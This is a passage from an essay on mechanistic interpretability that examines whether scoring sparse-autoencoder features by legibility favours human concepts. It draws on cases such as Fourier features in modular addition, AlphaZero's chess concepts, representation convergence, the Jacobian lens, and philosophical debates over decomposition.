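and the matching one for the sine. To score each possible answer c, it computed cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.

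At frequency 14, increasing a number by 1 moves it 14/113 of the way around the circle, or about 45 degrees. The numbers 130 and 17 are at the same point because they differ by 14 full turns. But 25 is almost at that point too. Its cosine is 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, 17, so this frequency barely separates them. At frequency 35, the cosine for 25 is −0.99. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their cosines, so that only the correct answer had a high cosine at all of them.

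Nanda and colleagues have strong causal evidence for this account. Removing the five key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly. A weighted sum of the five cosines also explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores.

The usual scoring procedure would probably fail on one of these features. The seven numbers with the highest values of cos(w₁₄a) are 0, 8, 16, 24, 89, 97 and 105. An explainer might write "multiples of 8", which fits only four of them. The cosine also varies smoothly and is positive for 57 of the 113 numbers, so a test that divides inputs into active and inactive ones would discard most of the information in it. A researcher who chose a decomposition with clearer labels, such as one with a feature for each number, would be rejecting the variables that the network computes with.

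But people did come to understand the Fourier features. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls the network's algorithm "completely understandable", and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains to philosophers that the algorithm represents numbers as rotations and combines them. By Freiesleben's definition, Fourier components were already human concepts, since mathematicians use and discuss them. The case therefore shows that a quick test can miss even a well-known human concept when nobody expects to find it. It isn't evidence that networks have concepts beyond human reach.

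Once researchers know what a structure looks like, they can recognise it more easily elsewhere. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar periodic features in a network that generates images of the answers, and tested them partly by following Nanda and colleagues' analysis. But modular addition is an unusually favourable case because it has a known mathematical structure and so few inputs that researchers can test them all. *A Toy Model of Universality* notes that Fourier transforms are specific to this task, so they give us no general vocabulary for language models.

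### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

AlphaZero is a harder test because it plays chess better than any person, so some of its knowledge may be new to us. Schut and colleagues looked for such knowledge and tried to teach it. AlphaZero chooses moves by searching ahead through possible continuations. The team compared the activations along its preferred continuation with those along worse ones, and looked for a vector v such that

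v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the activation on the preferred continuation and z⁻ the activation on a worse one. They also kept the sum of the absolute values in v as small as possible, so that each concept would involve few dimensions. No human labels were necessary.

They then applied two filters. First, a concept had to be teachable, meaning that positions illustrating it helped another AI system improve faster at similar positions. Random vectors brought no such improvement. Second, the concept had to contain information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games.

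One resulting concept involves moving pieces across the whole board. In the team's example, most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook and attack the exposed black king. AlphaZero instead retreated its queen so that it could regroup on the other side of the board. This took time and relieved the pressure on the king, but it was the only plan that kept White's advantage. The team found it hard to label such concepts without oversimplifying them, so it taught the concepts through examples.

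Four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and took another test, in which all four found more of AlphaZero's moves than before. If each had been equally likely to do better or worse by chance, all four would have improved about 6% of the time.

Schut and colleagues call this a preliminary study and a proof of concept. They compared each grandmaster's results with their own earlier ones, so some of the improvement could come from practice with this kind of puzzle. The grandmasters may also have learned AlphaZero's general style instead of the particular concepts. The discovered concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in unusual ways, so some of the "new" concepts may be new judgments about when an old idea applies.

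The selection problem also applies here, because the team kept only concepts that another system could learn. The grandmasters' success is therefore little evidence about the concepts that failed this test. But the test favours human concepts much less than an ordinary interpretability score does, since a concept must be learnable from examples but needn't be familiar or have a name. It selected concepts that a one-sentence description would probably have distorted.

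Familiar concepts may describe some layers of a network better than others. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another chess network, a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy was only 50–65% in deeper layers. They interpret this as a drift toward alien representations, but the concepts may still have been present in the deeper layers in a form that their method couldn't detect. If the drift is real, interpretability scores would favour early layers over the ones closest to the network's decisions.

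### Simple features dominate the activity

A different bias can arise before anyone describes a feature. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned two yes-or-no classifications of the same inputs. One was easy because it depended on a linear feature, and the other was hard because it depended on a highly non-linear one. The network learned both perfectly, and its last step was the same for each. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one only about 5%.

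Even the units that encoded the hard feature usually carried more information about the easy one. A researcher who labelled each unit by what best explained its activity would therefore think the network mostly performed the easy task. Standard methods for finding directions or comparing networks had the same problem because they treat variance as a measure of importance.

Lampinen and colleagues attribute the imbalance mainly to the order in which networks learn features and the variety of ways they can compute them. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned early take up more of the activity. Training the hard task first narrowed the gap. A network can also compute a non-linear feature such as XOR in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another, which spreads the feature's variance over more dimensions.

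The result matters for SAEs because their reconstruction error is also a measure of variance. Leaving out the easy feature would increase the error about ten times as much as leaving out the hard one, although each determines one of the network's two outputs. An SAE that captured 89% of the variance, like the TopK SAEs on GPT-2, could completely miss a feature as weak as the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues didn't test SAEs, so this is an inference from how the loss works. If it is right, some features will be missing from the decomposition before anyone computes interpretability scores.

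This is a bias toward features that are easy for a network to compute, not toward human concepts. The two biases would reinforce each other if easily computed features were also easier to describe. Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features that are easiest to detect and neglect equally important ones. They think this effect would be worse if the easily detected features were also the easiest to interpret.

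One could object that the network isn't biased, because the variance reflects a real difference between the features. Lampinen and colleagues agree that the easy feature has a real causal role, but reply that the bias is in what researchers infer from the activity. Interventions can confirm that a feature matters, but they don't fully solve the problem. Researchers usually intervene on features that they have already found with the same variance-based methods, so a successful intervention doesn't show that the list of features is complete.

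They suggest starting from the network's behaviour. In the two-task network, the strongly represented features would leave one of the outputs unexplained, so researchers would know to keep looking. Someone studying a language model could likewise ask which of its abilities a legible decomposition fails to explain, although nobody has a complete list of those abilities.

### Do we need new words?

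Hewitt and colleagues think inventing words for machine concepts is part of the solution. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a language model whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. A new label encourages people to look for differences instead of assuming from a familiar one that the whole human concept is there.

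They also tried out the idea by teaching a language model new words. They trained only the vectors that represent these words, and the model could then follow prompts that used them. Two of the words stood for human concepts, the length and diversity of responses, and a third stood for the model's own concept of a good response.

The most direct objection to the need for new words is that existing words can describe any concept if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true, but reply that long descriptions are too cumbersome to combine and reuse. Their reply supports new words only as a convenience, which is weaker than their paper's titular claim that we can't understand AI using our existing vocabulary. Nanda and colleagues used existing terms from trigonometry to explain how a network performs modular addition.

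Hewitt and colleagues also assume that people and machines have different concepts, so their paper isn't independent evidence of this. Their main example is AlphaGo's surprising 37th move in a 2016 game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. They say the general idea behind the move is still not understood, and they expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as systems become more capable. Others argue that networks will converge on human-like concepts as they improve. A new label would be misleading if a feature turned out to match the human concept closely.

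Naming a feature also isn't the same as understanding it. An explainer could give every illegible feature its own new word, but a scorer couldn't use those words until it had learned from examples when each applied. Hewitt and colleagues recognise this, and say that a useful new word should refer to something just beyond what people already understand, which would make teaching the concept the hard part.

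### Quick scores and slower understanding

The Fourier and chess cases suggest that much of the bias may come from quick scoring rather than from a fixed limit on what people can understand. An automated explainer quickly generates a tentative explanation from a small sample of passages, and people doing an intruder task see only a handful. In the Fourier case, Nanda and colleagues analysed the network's weights, broke its activity down into frequencies and tested their account by removing parts of that activity. In the chess case, the grandmasters learned from worked examples. A feature that scores low because people don't recognise it immediately could still be easy to learn.

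Researchers could test this by scoring features before and after teaching. People or language models would try to predict when a feature is active, study examples with the correct answers, and try again on new inputs. Random directions would serve as a control, as random vectors did in the teachability test for AlphaZero's concepts. If scores for unfamiliar features improved far more than scores for random directions, the original scores would have underestimated those features. If they didn't improve, the features might be noise or too difficult for these learners.

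The known cases probably exaggerate how often efforts to understand a feature succeed, because researchers are more likely to publish a successful explanation than a failed attempt. Some computations may also be unreadable in practice. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The calculation is systematic, but its intermediate steps look meaningless to anyone without the key. This kind of encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, and they suggest that such inefficiency may push networks toward more readable forms.

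Nanda and colleagues needed a detailed study to explain one small network that did a single task. That much effort isn't practical for most features of a large SAE, so researchers will have to rely on quick scores. In practice, those scores would still favour human concepts even if people could eventually understand every feature.

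## Could legibility still be evidence of real structure?

A preference for human concepts would do little harm if networks mostly used human concepts. With the hypothetical pass rates given above for a strict test, selection would make a network with 90% familiar features appear to have 99%. Defenders of the criterion can argue that human concepts are that common, or that a legible feature is likely to be real regardless of how common human concepts are. They have four arguments of this kind, and a fifth about whether a preference for familiar concepts is a bias at all.

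### Would a clear pattern be a coincidence?

Suppose the 20 passages in which a feature is active are all about refusals, such as declining a dinner invitation, turning down a job or saying no to a marriage proposal. If 1% of all passages are about refusals and the feature's activity had nothing to do with the content of the text, the chance that all 20 would be about refusals is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. It seems far more likely that the network represents refusal.

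This calculation compares the feature with one that is active at random, so it doesn't rule out the kind of artefacts found in null baselines. Those artefacts follow patterns in the text, which is why random directions in BERT and SAEs on untrained transformers can look so interpretable. Selection makes the problem worse. If a coincidence has a one in 10,000 chance of happening to any given feature, we should expect about 13 examples in a dictionary of 131,000 features, and researchers may choose to publish those 13.

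Legibility is still some evidence of real structure when a feature responds to the same idea in different wordings. An untrained network can pass on the identity of the token "papers", but "declined", "turned down" and "said no" share no token, so something else has to group them. Random networks rarely produced high-scoring features that were active on many different words. The passages might still share other words, such as "unfortunately" or "invitation", so a good test would include passages about people who accept invitations.

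A feature that passes this test might still be a by-product that the network never uses. The match would be much harder to dismiss as coincidence if a separate kind of evidence linked the feature to the same concept, for example if the feature also made the network more likely to write about refusals.

### Human text rewards human concepts

A language model learns to predict text written by people who chose their words using human concepts. Suppose recognising a legal citation raises the probability a model gives to the correct next token from 0.1% to 20%. The training loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability, so it falls by ln 200, or about 5.3. If tracking writers' concepts is an efficient way to predict their words, and training tends to find efficient methods, a good language model should represent many of those concepts.

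This argument is much weaker for a model trained only on protein sequences, because evolution shaped those sequences and nobody wrote them to express an idea. The model's features will match a biologist's concepts only where biologists have already found the regularities that help with prediction. Image models are in between. People decide what to photograph and how to label it, but the way light falls on a sweater doesn't depend on anyone's concept of a sweater. The human scores for vision models fit this account only loosely. A model trained on human labels scored highest, but CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from images paired with text, did not clearly score higher than models trained on images alone.

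Language models can apply human concepts even to data that people did not write. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the raw amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They could read words for the protein's biological function from the model's middle layers, presumably because the model had also learned from text about such proteins.

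However, text contains many regularities that its writers never had in mind. Gurnee and colleagues found one SAE feature for the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and another for the variable in a program loop that counts down. People can understand these descriptions, but few would have thought to look for the features. A network of limited size might also do better to represent more useful patterns instead of rare concepts. If the citation concept helps with one token in 10,000, it reduces the average loss by only about 0.0005.

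Language models are trained to predict what people write, which gives us a reason to expect many human concepts somewhere in them. But we can't infer from this which legible features a model uses or how finely it divides them, since representing "blue", "square" and "blue square" would each help it predict text about blue squares. The argument is also weaker for anything a model learns later by trial and error, if the reward doesn't depend on predicting what people write.

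### Do different systems converge on the same concepts?

Human concepts may be common because they are good ways for any system to describe the world. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth observes that only a small part of the information about a system usually matters far away from it. He proposes that most human concepts are summaries of this information, and that a wide range of cognitive architectures converge on approximately the same ones. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives the example of a gas. Chaos quickly wipes out the details of how its molecules are moving, but the average energy remains, so anyone predicting the gas's later state should track its energy.

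Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this idea into a theorem about two agents that make the same predictions using different internal variables. In the simplest case, let X₁ and X₂ be the states of a gas at two distant times. A variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Λ accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so they are independent once we know Λ.
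- Λ can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Suppose one agent uses Λ and the other uses a variable M that meets the first condition, so once we know M, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone. If Λ could still vary once we knew M, X₁ would give further information about X₂ by revealing Λ, which would violate the condition. M must therefore determine Λ, so the first agent's concept can be translated into the second agent's terms. Wentworth and Lorell also show that, without further assumptions, no broader conditions would guarantee a translation.

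The theorem applies to agents that already agree in their predictions. It doesn't show that any particular human concept is a natural latent, or which variable a network uses as a unit. A feature for "blue square" determines whether an object is blue, so we can translate one into the other, but this doesn't help us choose between the two dictionaries. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote out formal proofs of several of Wentworth's results, but criticised the research programme's progress and relevance to AI alignment.

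The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, has had far more empirical testing. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes it as the hypothesis that models trained on different data, even different kinds of data such as images and text, represent inputs more similarly as they perform better. They may be converging toward a shared representation of the world.

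The evidence for this came from neighbour overlap. Researchers give two models the same inputs and find each input's nearest neighbours in each model's activation space. If an input has ten nearest neighbours in each model and four of them are the same, the overlap is 0.4. With 1,000 inputs, chance would give about 0.01. Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses all the pairwise similarities. If Kᵢⱼ and Lᵢⱼ are the similarities between inputs i and j in the two models, after centring,

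CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) tests whether these scores rise with model size for reasons unrelated to convergence. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers allow 2,304. If the comparisons were independent and contained only noise, the best score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average for the 12-layer models and about 3.5 for the 48-layer models.

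*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) corrected for such effects by comparing each score with scores from randomly permuted data. It found that the upward trend in CKA and other global measures largely disappeared, while the trend in neighbour overlap remained. As models got larger, their representations increasingly matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart the inputs were.

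In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove a trend in CKA when applied to the best match across layers. They therefore consider global convergence an open question. Agreement about neighbours is better supported, since it survived the correction.

Similarity between models also isn't necessarily learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.612 for trained models but 0.864 for randomly initialised ones, so training had made the models less alike by this measure. The remaining similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, and the paper attributes it to shared architecture and shared statistics of language. That explanation may not be complete, because trained models could be similar for different reasons than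 untrained ones. But a high CKA is not enough to show that models have learned the same structure in the world.

Neighbour overlap and CKA depend on the distances or similarities between activations, not on how anyone divides the activations into features, so even complete convergence between models would not show which decomposition to choose. For example, two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model decompose identical activations, so both measures would be perfect, yet the two SAEs on Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their features.

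Convergence between models also wouldn't show that they had converged on human concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity alone can't establish what a representation is about, and that the convergence hypothesis may mistake spurious correlations for genuine representation. It suggests studying what representations do when a system performs a task.

### Concepts a model can put into words

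Gurnee and colleagues studied this kind of role. They looked for representations that are verbalizable, meaning that the model is in a position to put them into words even if it doesn't do so. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation would affect what the model writes. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the activation at that layer and h_final is the activation at the end of the network, for the same token or a later one. They averaged over 1,000 text samples to find effects that hold across contexts. Combining J_ℓ with the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The J-space consists of activations that are sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive strengths.

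The lens often reveals steps that the model never writes down. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", the word "spider" appeared in the lens. When the team replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In a larger set of two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time.

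To check whether a direction outside the J-space would have worked just as well, the team also found concepts' directions without using the lens. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped each part separately.

| | Model names an item it is thinking of | Model answers a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance inside the J-space | 6–7% | 10–15% |
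| Success when swapping the J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Success when swapping the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Success when swapping the remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Success in the first column means the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs. In the second column, it means the new answer was the most likely output. A small part of each representation therefore had most of the effect, and the rest worked mainly by changing the J-space.

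The J-space mattered for some tasks but not others. In one test, the team gave the model a Spanish passage and a question about it, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations for the question. The model then named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when the team made the same replacement and asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the strongest J-space directions had little effect on classifying sentiment or answering multiple-choice questions, but the heaviest removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero.

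Later parts of the network also seem to respond more strongly to these directions than to others. In the middle layers, the next block of neurons amplified them up to about ten times as much as random directions. Some of this amplification may result from how the team defined the directions, since the lens picks out directions that affect later layers. But the network also amplified SAE features closely aligned with the J-space more than other SAE features, and the team had not trained the SAE to find such effects.

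This is the best evidence that human-readable concepts can have a special role in a model, and it supplies the independent check that the coincidence argument lacked. One SAE feature was active on the phrases "strictly positive", "in the range of 0, 1" and "restricted by a half-plane". The lens, which doesn't use the text that activates a feature, linked this feature to words for "limit" in several languages. An artefact of the text samples would be unlikely to produce that match.

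But a feature can be legible without being verbalizable. The features for page ranges and loop variables have clear descriptions, but the words the lens gives for them are unrelated to those descriptions. Such features make up most of the dictionary. After the team excluded features that simply cause the model to write a particular token next, at most about 15% of SAE features in any layer were in the J-space. The J-space also never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations. A high interpretability score doesn't show whether a feature belongs to this small part of the model, because features outside it can score well too.

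Lens kurtosis is a better guide. It measures how strongly a feature's direction favours a few words over the rest of the vocabulary. The "limit" feature had a kurtosis of 20.9, compared with 0.3 for the loop variable and 0.5 for the page range. Researchers could test whether legibility adds anything by comparing the interpretability scores of features with high and low kurtosis.

Even inside the J-space, words may not be the right units. There are more J-space directions than dimensions, so an activation can again have several decompositions. After the model read "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean", which look more like aspects of one idea than separate ideas. Dehaene and Naccache, who developed the theory of consciousness behind the study, similarly suggest that the 25 or so active concepts may often be facets of a single object or scene (Dehaene, Naccache and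 colleagues, 2026, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

The method searches only for directions tied to words, so it also can't show that everything in this part of the model is verbal. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the real workspace may contain more than the J-space, and that people can't make sense of some of the lens's output. They suggest that words may be privileged because a language model can act only by producing tokens. If so, we shouldn't expect the same result in a model that predicts protein structures or plays chess. Their main results come from Anthropic's models, although the external commentary includes Neel Nanda's partial replication on an open-weight model.

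### Is a preference for familiar concepts a bias?

One possible reply to the charge of bias is that nobody can learn from examples without preferring some concepts to others. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with the invented word "grue". Something is grue if it is green and first examined before 2030, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined in 2031. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains that induction requires distinguishing projectible predicates, which we can extend to new cases, from predicates we can't extend.

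Explanations of features have the same problem. "Active on refusals" and "active on refusals in the passages tested so far, and on fruit everywhere else" fit the test data equally well, so a scorer that applied them correctly would give them the same score. Swoyer (2003), in *Supplement to Relativism*, compares this kind of problem to drawing a curve through a set of points. Many curves will fit the points no matter how many we have, so we need some way to restrict the choice.

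The date in the definition of "grue" is not enough reason to reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* points out that cosmologists can use concepts such as "within 30 milliseconds of the big bang" in good hypotheses. "Grue" also isn't complicated in itself, since someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

Goodman's solution was to favor "green" over "grue" because "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. Kahane argues in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* that this is inadequate, and it might seem to make good reasoning depend on an accident of language. One way to support entrenchment is to consider a version of "grue" with an earlier date, such as 2000, whose prediction that emeralds would be blue after that date would already have failed. "Green"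 would then have a record of success as well as a history of use.

This gives us a good reason to describe a feature as active on refusals rather than on refusals and untested fruit. It gives us less reason to prefer one decomposition to another, because "blue" and "blue square" are both made of entrenched words. The track record of human concepts also comes mostly from predicting the world, not the inside of a network. That record is relevant to a language model, which learns from descriptions of the world, but much less relevant to a network that learned chess by playing against itself.

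An unfamiliar description can be a warning sign. A feature for "words that start with S, except *short*" sounds like "grue", and it was a product of the sparsity penalty. But the Fourier features in the modular addition network would also look arbitrary to most people, even though such concepts are well established in mathematics. So induction requires some preference among concepts, but not a preference for everyday ones. That preference becomes a harmful bias if researchers keep it after interventions show that another set of concepts predicts the network better.

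### Where the case is strongest

Legibility is most credible as evidence of real structure in the middle layers of large language models that learned mainly from human text. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space had its distinctive role from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. The best candidates are features that are active on the same concept across many wordings, make the model more likely to use words for that concept, and change its answers on tasks that require the concept.

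Legibility is weaker evidence of real structure for features that follow a single token, for most grammatical and formatting features, and for features in the last few layers, where a direction may stand only for the next word. A clear description of one of these features can be accurate, but its clarity adds little evidence that the network treats the feature as a unit. Legibility has some support as evidence in image models trained on labels that people supplied. It has the least support in networks trained only on proteins or self-play, because neither their training data nor their outputs favor concepts that people can name.

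## What part should the criterion play when several decompositions remain?

Causal tests and null baselines can eliminate some decompositions of a network, but several may remain. How researchers should then use interpretability scores depends partly on what they think a decomposition is. If a network has one correct list of parts, interpretability matters only as evidence of what those parts are, but if a decomposition is a tool for people, being interpretable is part of what makes it good.

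### Legibility as a clue to the true parts

Realists about decomposition think there is a fact about which parts a network has. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the aim as carving a network "at its joints", and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines features as fundamental units that don't separate into simpler factors.

A realist can treat legibility as evidence that a decomposition has found the network's true features. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used an automated interpretability index to compare neurons in image networks with other directions in activation space. Some of these directions were more interpretable than the neurons, and the paper presents the comparison as a test of superposition. This reasoning makes sense if true features tend to be more legible than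 arbitrary mixtures of them. But the evidence is fallible, because a mixture such as "blue square" can be just as legible.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that realists also need evidence that singles out one explanation, though it doesn't reject realism. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The salmon appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures because the researchers hadn't corrected for running many statistical tests.

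It describes an interpretability task by three choices: a distribution μ of questions about the network, a set ℰ of admissible explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. An explanation e has the expected error

L(e) = average over questions q from μ of D(true answer to q, e's answer to q).

The task is identifiable if only one explanation in ℰ has the lowest error, ignoring differences that don't matter. For example, the two coloured-shape dictionaries tie if μ covers only the four activations, but questions about interventions on "blue" could separate them. Removing questions never breaks a tie between explanations that are correct on every question.

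### A restriction or a prior

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a preference for simplicity or a similar quality can either restrict the set ℰ or act as a prior, a judgment made before testing about which explanations are more probable. Likewise, requiring a minimum interpretability score restricts the set, while preferring higher scores can act as a prior.

Favoring legible decompositions can have a very different effect from considering only legible ones. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking that a legible decomposition is three times as likely to be right as an illegible rival. Causal tests then give results that are ten times as likely if the rival is right. The odds for the legible decomposition become 3 to 10, a probability of 23%. If the researcher had considered only legible decompositions, the rival would have had a probability of zero from the start, and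 no test result could have raised it.

If the tests don't distinguish the decompositions, the odds stay at 3 to 1, and the researcher's 75% confidence in the legible one comes entirely from the prior. The paper recommends reporting such choices so that readers can treat them as assumptions rather than findings. It also recommends reporting every explanation that fits equally well instead of picking one arbitrarily.

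Even with a prior, more than one explanation may remain. In the paper's example, a symmetry of the model turns two equally simple explanations into each other, so any preference that respects the symmetry must rank them equally.

### Is legibility an explanatory virtue?

A realist who starts out favoring legible decompositions needs a reason to think they are more likely to be right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish explanatory virtues, which make an explanation more likely to be true, from explanatory values, which are whatever scientists care about in practice. Legibility is a value in interpretability research, but it isn't on their list of virtues. The virtues they consider most important for choosing between explanations are simplicity, success in predicting new phenomena, and being hard to vary.

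An explanation is hard to vary if changing its details would make it less accurate or more complicated. In an example adapted from the physicist David Deutsch, a Greek myth says that winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad whenever her daughter visits Hades. The myth is easy to understand, but we could replace its characters without changing its predictions. The tilt of the Earth's axis is harder to understand, but each detail of that explanation matters, and it also predicts that the seasons are reversed in the southern hemisphere. If we chose the more legible explanation, we would choose the myth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a similar worry about SAEs, because some features may hardly affect the network's output, which makes their strengths effectively free parameters.

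Legibility has more in common with simplicity. One of their measures of simplicity is the length of an explanation in bits, given a background theory. By this measure, a short English description is simple for someone who already knows its concepts. A mathematician can describe a feature in the modular addition network as "the cosine at frequency 14", but someone who had never heard of cosines would need a much longer description.

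Description length can also favour a decomposition for reasons other than legibility. If three colours and three shapes form nine equally common combinations, an ideal code needs about 3.2 bits per input with either the attribute dictionary or the combination dictionary. The attribute dictionary has the shorter total description because it stores six directions rather than nine. This result depends on the code, since one that treats every feature as independent needs fewer bits per input for the combinations than for the attributes.

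The closest thing to legibility in their framework is local decodability, which they discuss in an appendix as a possible further virtue. An explanation is locally decodable if someone can look up one part without working through the whole. This matters for human understanding, but it doesn't require familiar concepts. A decomposition into Fourier components could be locally decodable even if most people needed training to read the components.

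### Purposes and standpoints

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, challenge the assumption that there is one true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without treating any of these levels as the only real one. A neuron's firing may be a single step in one explanation, while another explains the firing itself by describing ion channels opening and closing. Williams and colleagues would judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. Their argument from biological levels is most convincing when one decomposition is finer than another, and less so when two are equally fine but divide the same activity differently.

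For a pragmatist, legibility can matter without being evidence of truth. If engineers need to find and repair a model's errors, a decomposition they can't read is no use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes measuring an explanation's usefulness directly, by how much it raises the chance that someone fixes an error. Suppose engineers fix 40% of errors with a decomposition and 25% without it. If they also fix 40% when given plausible descriptions from a randomised network, the benefit doesn't come from information about the network they are repairing.

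A pragmatist who only wants to steer a model automatically might give legibility no weight. Choosing a decomposition because people can use it also gives pragmatists no reason to conclude that the network computes with human concepts, an inference realists would like to make.

Perspectivists hold that scientific knowledge always comes from some standpoint. In *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006), the philosopher Ronald Giere compared theories to colour vision. Animals with different colour receptors can see the same surface differently without any being mistaken. Similarly, a legible decomposition describes a network from the standpoint of readers with particular concepts. The standpoint affects which distinctions the description makes, but not whether its predictions come true. If a feature's description implies that amplifying the feature will cause refusals, and amplifying it doesn't, the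 description is wrong from every standpoint.

Michela Massimi, who defends a version of this view called perspectival realism, adds that claims made from one perspective should hold up when people assess them from others. A researcher who finds a "refusal" feature by reading passages could ask whether someone studying only the network's weights would also find a mechanism for refusal. A legibility score can't substitute for that check because it comes from only one perspective.

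### Keeping only what the rivals share

A structural realist would look for what the surviving decompositions have in common. The philosopher John Worrall defended structural realism in 1989 by pointing out that Fresnel's equations for light survived in Maxwell's later theory, although physicists eventually abandoned the ether that Fresnel thought light travelled through. Worrall advised believing in the structure that survives, not in the particular things a theory says have that structure.

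The two coloured-shape dictionaries share quite a lot of structure. The four attribute directions span four dimensions. The four combinations span only three, because

blue square + red circle = blue circle + red square.

Those three dimensions include a colour axis (blue minus red) and a perpendicular shape axis (square minus circle). A structural realist could therefore accept that the network represents colour and shape separately, while leaving open whether its units are "blue" and "square" or "blue square". Likewise, where SAE features vary between training runs but occupy the same region of activation space, a structural realist would treat only the region as real. Legibility could help people describe the shared structure, but it couldn't justify choosing one set of directions over another.

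This cautious policy can discard a real feature that a large dictionary contains but smaller ones missed. It can also accept too much if it allows any translation between decompositions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites evidence that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to a chosen causal model. Structural realists therefore need to limit the translations they allow, for example to linear ones, and compare the agreement they find with a null baseline.

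### Does legibility stop pluralism from accepting anything?

Requiring legible features excludes some decompositions. In experiments by Heap and colleagues, features scored near chance when each token got a new random vector every time it occurred. A pluralist could reject that decomposition as illegible without claiming to know the true one.

A lookup table of the training data would have legible features, because a researcher could describe each one by quoting the one passage that activates it. A pluralist therefore needs a test of generalisation to exclude the table. It would fail such a test because it can't reconstruct activations for new passages.

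Many legible features can also share the same description. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) analyses 722 SAE features from two language models, using labels that people had written for an earlier study of circuits. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 features.

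McCann measured how much a label reveals about which feature it belongs to with

information = log₂ N − Σ (nₐ / N) log₂ nₐ,

where N is the number of features and nₐ is the number with label a. Identifying one of 722 features takes about 9.5 bits, and the labels provide 6.65 on average. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely features.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for someone choosing a dictionary for one layer. The "plural nouns" features came from 18 layers, and a network may well represent plurals in many of them. The most common labels mostly concern grammatical number or gender, so features on other subjects may share a label less often. Some features with the same label also had notes that distinguished them, such as "algebra contexts" or "multiple languages".

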